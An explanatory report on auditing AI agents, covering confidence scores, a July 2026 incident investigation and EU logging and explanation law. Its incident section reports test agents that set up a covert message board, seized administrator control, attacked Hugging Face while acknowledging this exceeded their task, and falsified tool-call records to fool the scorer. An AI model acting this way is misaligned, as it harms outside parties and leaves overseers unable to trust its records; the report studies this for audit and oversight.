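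All the explanations came from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stronger model might write better summaries without the extra steps. Direct summaries failed altogether for 99 of the 548 traces, in some cases because the trace was too long for the researchers' service plan.

The raters judged the explanations, but nobody tested whether reading one helped users understand a run better or accept fewer wrong answers. It might not, since the checklist of requirements in the third Magentic-UI study did not help people catch more errors. An explanation that points out unsupported requirements might work better than a checklist ticked according to the agent's own claims, but only an experiment with users could show that. Vineis and colleagues state that their method doesn't assess whether the agent's final answer is correct.

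### What a displayed confidence score changes

Some interfaces might give the clerk a single confidence score instead of an explanation. Most available experiments on such scores test AI advice about single decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people accepted advice more often when the displayed score was high. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

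Confidence scores can change how much a clerk relies on an agent without making the results more accurate. In an invented example, an agent processes 100 invoices. It gives 60 a score of 0.95 and handles 57 of those correctly. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.6 and handles 24 of those correctly. A clerk who accepts everything gets 81 right. A clerk who accepts the 60 high-scoring invoices and decides the other 40 alone still gets 81 right if 24 of those decisions are correct. If a supplier file helps the clerk get 36 of the 40 right, the total rises to 93.

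The gain is the number of low-scored cases times the difference between the person's accuracy and the agent's on those cases. In all three versions, the three wrong payments scored 0.95 go through. Invoice 1043, with its stated confidence of 0.95, would be among them. The score also has to separate right payments from wrong ones, which agents' scores often do poorly.

The same review reports similar results. In one experiment, explanations led people to accept more correct recommendations but not to reject more incorrect ones. Hedged wording lowered confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed it was right, but the accuracy they had observed had more effect on whether they accepted its advice. A record of how often the agent's past payments were correct may therefore influence a clerk more than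 a confidence score for the current payment.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), roughly 200 people rated their confidence in decisions they made with AI advice. Their average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict had no detectable effect on participants' confidence or on how much they said they relied on the AI. These ratings can't show whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

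The same score may also affect two clerks differently. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their own first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75), even after accounting for whether each answer was correct. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who relied more on an AI's advice became more confident in both themselves and the AI, regardless of how confident they had been at the start. People chose how closely to follow the advice, so relying on it may not be what raised their confidence.

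A company could instead have the clerk form a judgement before seeing the agent's. According to the experiments reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, such "cognitive forcing" may reduce overreliance but require extra effort. For example, the clerk might have to type in the supplier's account number from the company's file before the agent's payment request appears. For invoice 1043, the clerk would enter the account ending in 902, and the software could point out that the agent was about to pay a different account.

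## Incident investigations: what the records showed and missed

The clerks and developers in these studies knew which run to check, and the researchers usually knew the right answer. After a real incident, investigators may first have to work out which of many thousands of runs matter. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators described their evidence in unusual detail.

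The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks turned out to be impossible to solve as intended, and agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

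Two reports appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's own account, including how its staff responded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices to produce it.

### What the investigators had to work with

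METR mainly used a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its raw reasoning text. The message board copy had about 1.2 million entries, which made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access either. So the investigators couldn't test its decisions by changing the inputs and rerunning it, which the developer was able to do with the invoice agent. Their conclusions about why these agents acted as they did come from records of what the agents wrote and did.

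The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate times for the start and end of each run. METR estimated the missing times by interpolating between moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the known times tend to cluster, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. An ordinary execution trace includes start times, which would have made this work unnecessary.

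### Finding the runs that mattered

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what this set missed, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and METR found the writers of only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. After a larger check, it estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

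For METR's third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule. The set included every ExploitGym run by the two models from July 7 to 13 whose transcript mentioned the location of the message board. METR repeated its test with 100 new messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, so agents in the set probably wrote at least 95% of the messages. Some transcripts are cut short or have gaps where an agent's environment was reset, so METR estimates that the set contains a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

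Other auditors could use this test. Investigators who search for known signs of wrongdoing tend to find runs that look like what they already suspect. They can see how much the search missed by checking a random sample from a separate record. For example, an auditor of the invoice agent could pick random payments from the bank statement and check that each one has a trace.

METR's findings also changed on the third visit, when it first learned that agents had falsified some of their tool calls and that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in a project, was part of an agent's name.

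### Who did what among 1,200 agents

The arrows in the invoice agent's execution graph all stay within one run. In this incident, agents in separate runs influenced one another through the board, but one agent's transcript would show only that it had read an entry. METR matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, in effect adding arrows between runs.

Agents signed their messages with names they had chosen. METR was at first unsure whether each name always belonged to the same agent, but the fuller set of transcripts showed that it usually did. This let METR identify the agent that founded the board and a second agent on the same task that took over its notes and began assigning work. While active, this second agent sent about 10% of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with it, so the true share of agents that did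 could be from about 17% to 48%.

The coordinator sent some assignments related to the attack on Hugging Face, but METR found that other agents directed most of it. The coordinator's prominence on the board could easily have misled an investigator about who directed the attack.

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read them all. Many ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, someone reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need about 36 working years to finish them. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The model went through every transcript twelve times, each time looking for one type of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a person. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches.

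METR calls its AI analysts "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, one analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the action.

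GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected any. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the analysts produced well over a thousand pages.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concludes that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

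METR's analysts examined the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have more than one aim.

| Aim found in the reasoning text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
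| Work assigned by another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two aims, so these counts can't show which mattered more. When an analyst chose one main motive for each agent, about 60% were after the scorer and about 30% were after solutions or records of other attempts. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution, and might also show how the scorer had treated that attempt. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and agents that joined at other times may have had different aims.

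Better evidence for METR's conclusion is that stealing answers would have gained the agents little, because within hours of the board's creation they had worked out how to generate the answer that each task required. According to their reasoning text, they didn't simply submit these answers because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way.

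OpenAI ran no such check. An investigator who knew how the scoring really worked and saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why they kept going. The reasoning text records a belief about the scoring that explains their persistence. Their actions support this explanation, because agents on the board spent days looking for ways to make their answers appear legitimate.

Many agents might instead have joined mainly because others had, and then given the scorer as their reason. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Experiments with planted hints show that reasoning text can omit this kind of influence. The agents were also reading one another's messages, so their 97 similar reasons can't be treated as independent evidence.

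OpenAI offers a different kind of explanation, based on the model's training. Its researchers found that the main model had sometimes been rewarded in training for probing off-limits parts of its environment, and that such probing became more common during one training run. This could explain why the model was inclined to act this way, regardless of the aim an agent stated in July. The explanation is compatible with METR's conclusion, but METR's report doesn't test it because METR had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose.

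The reasoning text is clearer evidence of whether the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that agents often acknowledged exceeding their task but rarely changed course, although it based this on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

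Carreira's remark about breaking things may still be right in some cases. One agent continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. METR also searched for agents that tried to warn a person, and found three to six that had considered it but none that did.

### When the trace itself is false

Checking an agent's closing message against its trace works only if the trace is accurate. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified a tool call, so the transcript showed a false result or a command that had not run. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned a different word, and the agent celebrated the success in its reasoning text.

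The agents discussed these falsifications openly in their reasoning, apparently because they expected the scorer to read their actions but not their thoughts. Investigators could therefore use the reasoning to expose the false records. They can't always count on this, and METR says it may have missed subtler falsifications. Its sweep also missed some obvious ones, including one by the agent that had founded the board.

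OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's report that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two may be referring to different logs, or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after it was recorded. METR found no successful case of such a change either. The reports don't resolve the question, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

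A log kept by the service that receives an agent's requests would be a better check, as long as the agent can't alter it. The copy of the message board may not have met that condition, because OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but can't rule it out.

### Records that people saw, and records that nobody read

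OpenAI's chronology shows that its staff saw warning signs well before the attack. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to communicate. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The package store failed on July 4 after heavy use by the agents. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. Testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. People had read the evidence in June, but they let the run continue and the information didn't reach those leaders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning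 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes the company as missing some signs and failing to act on them.

During the attack, from July 11 to 13, the main problem was that no one was reading the records. OpenAI was storing the agents' reasoning text, but it had focused its monitoring on internal coding work, not on research tests like this one. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI already held transcripts that would have shown that the intrusion came from its own test.

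On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's own systems prompted another investigation. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on July 20 they told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package store. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The two companies made the connection only by comparing their records, nine days after the agents first compromised Hugging Face's production systems.

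OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made that assessment already knowing what the incident looked like, and its report gives no false alarm rate. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted effectively in June. To address this, OpenAI's new procedure tells staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

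### Why published incidents need outside checks

This incident became public partly because the victim had its own logs and a reason to publish. The investigation into what happened in July also made public the warning signs from May and June. Incidents that stay inside a company, or that nobody detects, are much less likely to become public.

Suppose companies detect 100 serious incidents, of which 20 affect outsiders. If they publish 15 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, 79% of published incidents affect outsiders, compared with 20% of all detected incidents. Because publication is selective, published cases can't show how often agents misbehave or how companies usually discover it.

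Even a detailed account by an honest company depends on which records its staff chose to examine. OpenAI's search for signs of intrusion missed most of the relevant activity, and METR's questions led the company to measure how much it had missed. OpenAI also revised its public account before its technical report came out. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes are not failures if each correction is dated and explained.

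METR's independence had limits too. OpenAI set the period for investigation, June 26 to July 13, and METR saw only one transcript from before July 6. The agreed questions excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning text, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR states that it disclosed every removal important to its conclusions.

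METR took no payment beyond the computing credit. It acknowledges that it considered how its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US transport safety board has after an accident. They also suggested requiring this by law for severe incidents if companies don't offer it.

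With more access, investigators could also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a company's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine both questions, and that METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The table below lists the related incidents separately because some took much longer to discover than others. METR reviewed only the attack on Hugging Face in detail.

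| Incident | Records available | Time to discovery | What was established | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board during training, from May 12 | Files on the board; training transcripts | About two weeks until an internal team noticed | Agents exchanged requests through a channel not meant for communication | How widespread such boards were |
| Takeover of the package store, June 26 | Security alerts; system records | One day to a related alert; nine days to find the administrator access | Agents gained administrator control | Why staff judged that the run could continue |
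| Attack on Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face's own records; 1.2 million board entries; about 1,300 transcripts | Hugging Face cut access within two days; OpenAI found its link after nine | About 700 agents took part, and many recognized that it was outside their task | The main motive; whether subtler falsified tool calls escaped notice |
| Attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, July 13–19 | Security alerts; system records; files the agents left behind | Six days after agents regained administrator access to the package store | Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Whether they altered any records |

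## Legal duties to keep records and explain decisions

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts only because OpenAI agreed to share them. In the European Union, two laws can require a company to keep records of an AI system or explain a decision to the person it affects. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the use of personal data. Both describe these duties in general terms, so a company has to work out for itself whether an agent's trace would satisfy them.

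### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act's duties on logging and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, school admissions or assessing a person's creditworthiness. An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people.

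A system is not high-risk just because it is an agent. The invoice agent pays suppliers, which is not an Annex III purpose, so the paper supplier couldn't use the Act to find out why its €4,820 payment went astray. The same software would probably be high-risk if a bank used it to assess borrowers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the systems a certification body is qualified to assess.

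In the table below, the provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds its own agent is both.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Make the system able to log events automatically | All high-risk | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
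| 13 | Provider | Give deployers the information they need to interpret and use the output | All high-risk | Same |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it | All high-risk | Same |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | All high-risk | Same |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls, monitor the system and assign competent overseers | All high-risk | Same |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain individual decisions | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, with some doubt |

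As of December 2026, most of these duties therefore do not bind anyone. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, just before the Annex III duties were due to start. The reasons given in its preamble for the delay are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

The amended text leaves it unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it gives rights only over high-risk systems, and the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed three sections by name, but not Article 86.

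The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed date until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent's developer may replace the underlying model several times before then, and the Omnibus does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

### What the logs must contain, and for how long

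Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must support three uses: finding situations where the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

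An execution trace records times, errors and the order of operations. But under OpenTelemetry's defaults, a bank's trace would show that an agent fetched a credit report, but not what the report contained. No one could tell from that trace whether the agent was misreading reports from one credit bureau. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and a log without contents is unlikely to meet that standard for credit decisions.

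A trace also leaves out most of what people do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. It also argues that many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The practical point is good, since a trace would not show whether a loan officer read anything before accepting a recommendation. The legal point is less convincing, because Article 12 expressly requires the names of human checkers only for biometric systems, which suggests that the legislators did not mean to require them everywhere.

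Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires. Six months may be too short for a bank if customers can complain years after a refusal. The duty covers only logs under a company's control, which also matters when the company rents a model. A bank that receives the model's reasoning only in encrypted form could store it for years without being able to read it.

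### Information and oversight for the people in charge

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the logs. Calibration results would be a useful addition to the instructions, but Article 13 does not require a confidence score for each decision.

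Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. People who are aware of this bias may still fall into it, and the checklist in the Magentic-UI study didn't help people catch more wrong answers.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight and recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that trigger intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A bank could go further and test its officers by adding some incorrect recommendations to their queue and counting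 how many they reject.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 86*). It can apply even when a human makes the final decision, if the deployer based that decision on the system's output. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

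Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, and the GDPR often does. Its Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can't always avoid this duty by having someone else make the final decision. In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

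In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what information people should get. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, but Dun & Bradstreet cited business secrets and gave only limited information (Taylor Wessing, 2025). An Austrian court found that this infringed the GDPR. When the customer tried to enforce that decision, another court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

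The CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Giving an applicant the agent's raw trace would probably not satisfy the GDPR, because a trace is a detailed description of every step. Giving her the agent's reasoning text would also be risky, because the text may be easy to read but not describe what the agent did with her data.

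Trade secrets do not cancel the right. A company that relies on them must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, as datenschutz notizen reports, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

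### An invented example: a refused loan

Suppose a woman who earns €2,400 a month applies for a loan with repayments of €300 a month. The bank refuses anyone whose total repayments would exceed 35% of income. The bank's AI agent reads her credit report and bank statements and counts another €240 a month for a car loan and €420 for other repayments. This brings the total to €960, or 40% of her income, so the agent recommends refusal with a confidence score of 0.91, and an officer agrees. But she had already repaid the car loan, and without it the figure would have been 30%.

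A useful letter to her would read: "Your repayments would take 40% of your income, and our limit is 35%. This includes €240 a month for a car loan. Without that loan, the figure would be 30%." She could then send proof that she had repaid the loan. Before sending the letter, the bank should test the explanation by removing the car loan from the file and rerunning the agent several times. If the agent still usually recommends refusal, the letter would be misleading.

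| Reader | What they need | Raw trace | Confidence score | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The reason the agent counted a repaid loan, and a way to prevent it | Useful if it includes the contents | Might flag similar cases for checking | Suggests a cause to test |
| Auditor | Evidence that the bank applies its rules to all applicants and keeps complete logs | Useful across many runs, alongside outside records | Useful only if compared with later outcomes | Can reveal broken rules in a sample |
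| Applicant | The facts that counted against her, and a way to correct them | Too long and technical | Doesn't identify the error | Useful only after testing and rewriting |

The score is especially hard for an auditor to assess. If 0.91 means that the applicant would probably fail to repay, nobody can check that prediction, because the bank never lends her the money. The auditor can check scores for approved loans, but those borrowers may differ from the people the bank refused.

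The letter meets the applicant's need because it gives her one fact to correct and explains why that fact matters. However, nobody has established that plain-language explanations of an agent's run help people catch errors.

Which law she can use depends on the officer's part in the decision. If the officer almost always accepts the agent's recommendation, she can argue that the decision was effectively automated and rely on the GDPR. If the officer actually weighed the case, Article 86 may fit better, once it clearly applies.

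### Detailed logs and data protection

To investigate this loan refusal, the developer would want the applicant's full bank statements. These might reveal medical costs, donations to a church and transfers from a partner who never applied for a loan. The GDPR limits companies to the personal data they need and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it. The applicant can also request a copy of her personal data, including data in the logs. Logging more detail therefore gives the bank more data to protect and, in some cases, hand over.

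The AI Act does not override these limits. Article 26, as quoted by activeMind.legal, applies the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. The Omnibus also leaves the GDPR in force for personal data processed under the Act. A bank therefore can't cite its logging duties to justify storing every statement indefinitely.

The bank could keep two records. A short decision record would contain the amounts used, the source of each, the rule, the recommendation and the officer's decision. The full contents would go into a separate encrypted store with fewer authorized readers and an earlier deletion date. This protects applicants, but after deletion nobody can rerun the agent on the original input. In the TraceElephant tests, missing inputs made faulty steps much harder to find, which suggests that deletion can seriously limit the developer's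 ability to diagnose errors.

### What makes a log credible to an outsider

An applicant or auditor who disputes a decision may also dispute the log, since the bank wrote and stored it. The log's credibility depends partly on whether it is complete, which an auditor can check as METR did, with a random sample from a separate record. If the auditor picks 60 refusal letters at random from the bank's correspondence and finds a trace for every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of refusals lack a trace.

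The auditor also needs to know that nobody altered the log. Software can give each entry rᵢ a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where H turns any text into a short code that, in practice, no one can reproduce with a different text. Changing entry 40 changes h₄₀ and every later fingerprint. A bank that controls the whole log could still edit an entry and recalculate the rest, so it should send the latest fingerprint to its auditor every day. Any later change to an entry from before that day would then be detectable.

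Fingerprints can also ease the conflict with data protection. If the chain covers encrypted contents, the bank can delete the decryption key for one applicant's file without breaking the chain. This helps only if no other copy of the key or contents remains. Even an unbroken chain can contain false entries. In the OpenAI incident, agents put false tool results into their own transcripts, and a perfect chain would have preserved them.

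Finally, the log has to identify the agent that acted. If five agents share one login to the loan system, the bank can't tell from that system's records which of them acted. OpenTelemetry has fields for an agent's name and version, but a developer's software can write anything there. Giving each agent its own signing key would link its entries to that key. The bank would still need to record which model and instructions the agent was using and who had authorized it to recommend refusals.

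*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), by Hu and colleagues, sets a higher standard. The paper argues that when every component follows its own rules and the combination still causes harm, nobody has the records needed to assign responsibility. In the loan example, the credit bureau might have sent an accurate report, every tool call might have succeeded, and the officer might have followed procedure. Hu and colleagues propose three requirements for provenance, the record of where an outcome came from:

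- Quantifiability: it measures how much each component and the party behind it contributed causally to the outcome.
- Traceability: it bases responsibility on causally verified records and on what each party was in a position to know.
- Interventionability: it accumulates continuously, so that people can intercept the system or recover from an error.

Article 12 requires no causal measurements, and the poor results of methods for locating faulty steps suggest that companies could not yet supply reliable ones. An auditor can already check whether a log is complete, unaltered and signed, but a percentage of responsibility for each component would be much harder to defend. Courts can also decide who is liable without such percentages, so the paper's description of responsibility as "uncomputable" without such records is too strong if it refers to legal responsibility.

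### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards should eventually make these duties more specific. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still at the earlier enquiry stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, refers to a 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC standard, but it describes a German version that is still in progress, so it does not confirm that the international standard has been published.

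ISO/IEC 24970 provides technical requirements, while the European standard is meant to give systems that follow it a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume those systems meet the corresponding parts of the Act. The presumption takes effect only after the standard is finished and a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal.

According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft European standard covers how to implement logging, what deployers should monitor and what the instructions must include. Companies would also use risk management to identify which events to log. Two banks with similar loan agents could therefore follow the same standard but keep different records because they assessed the risks differently.
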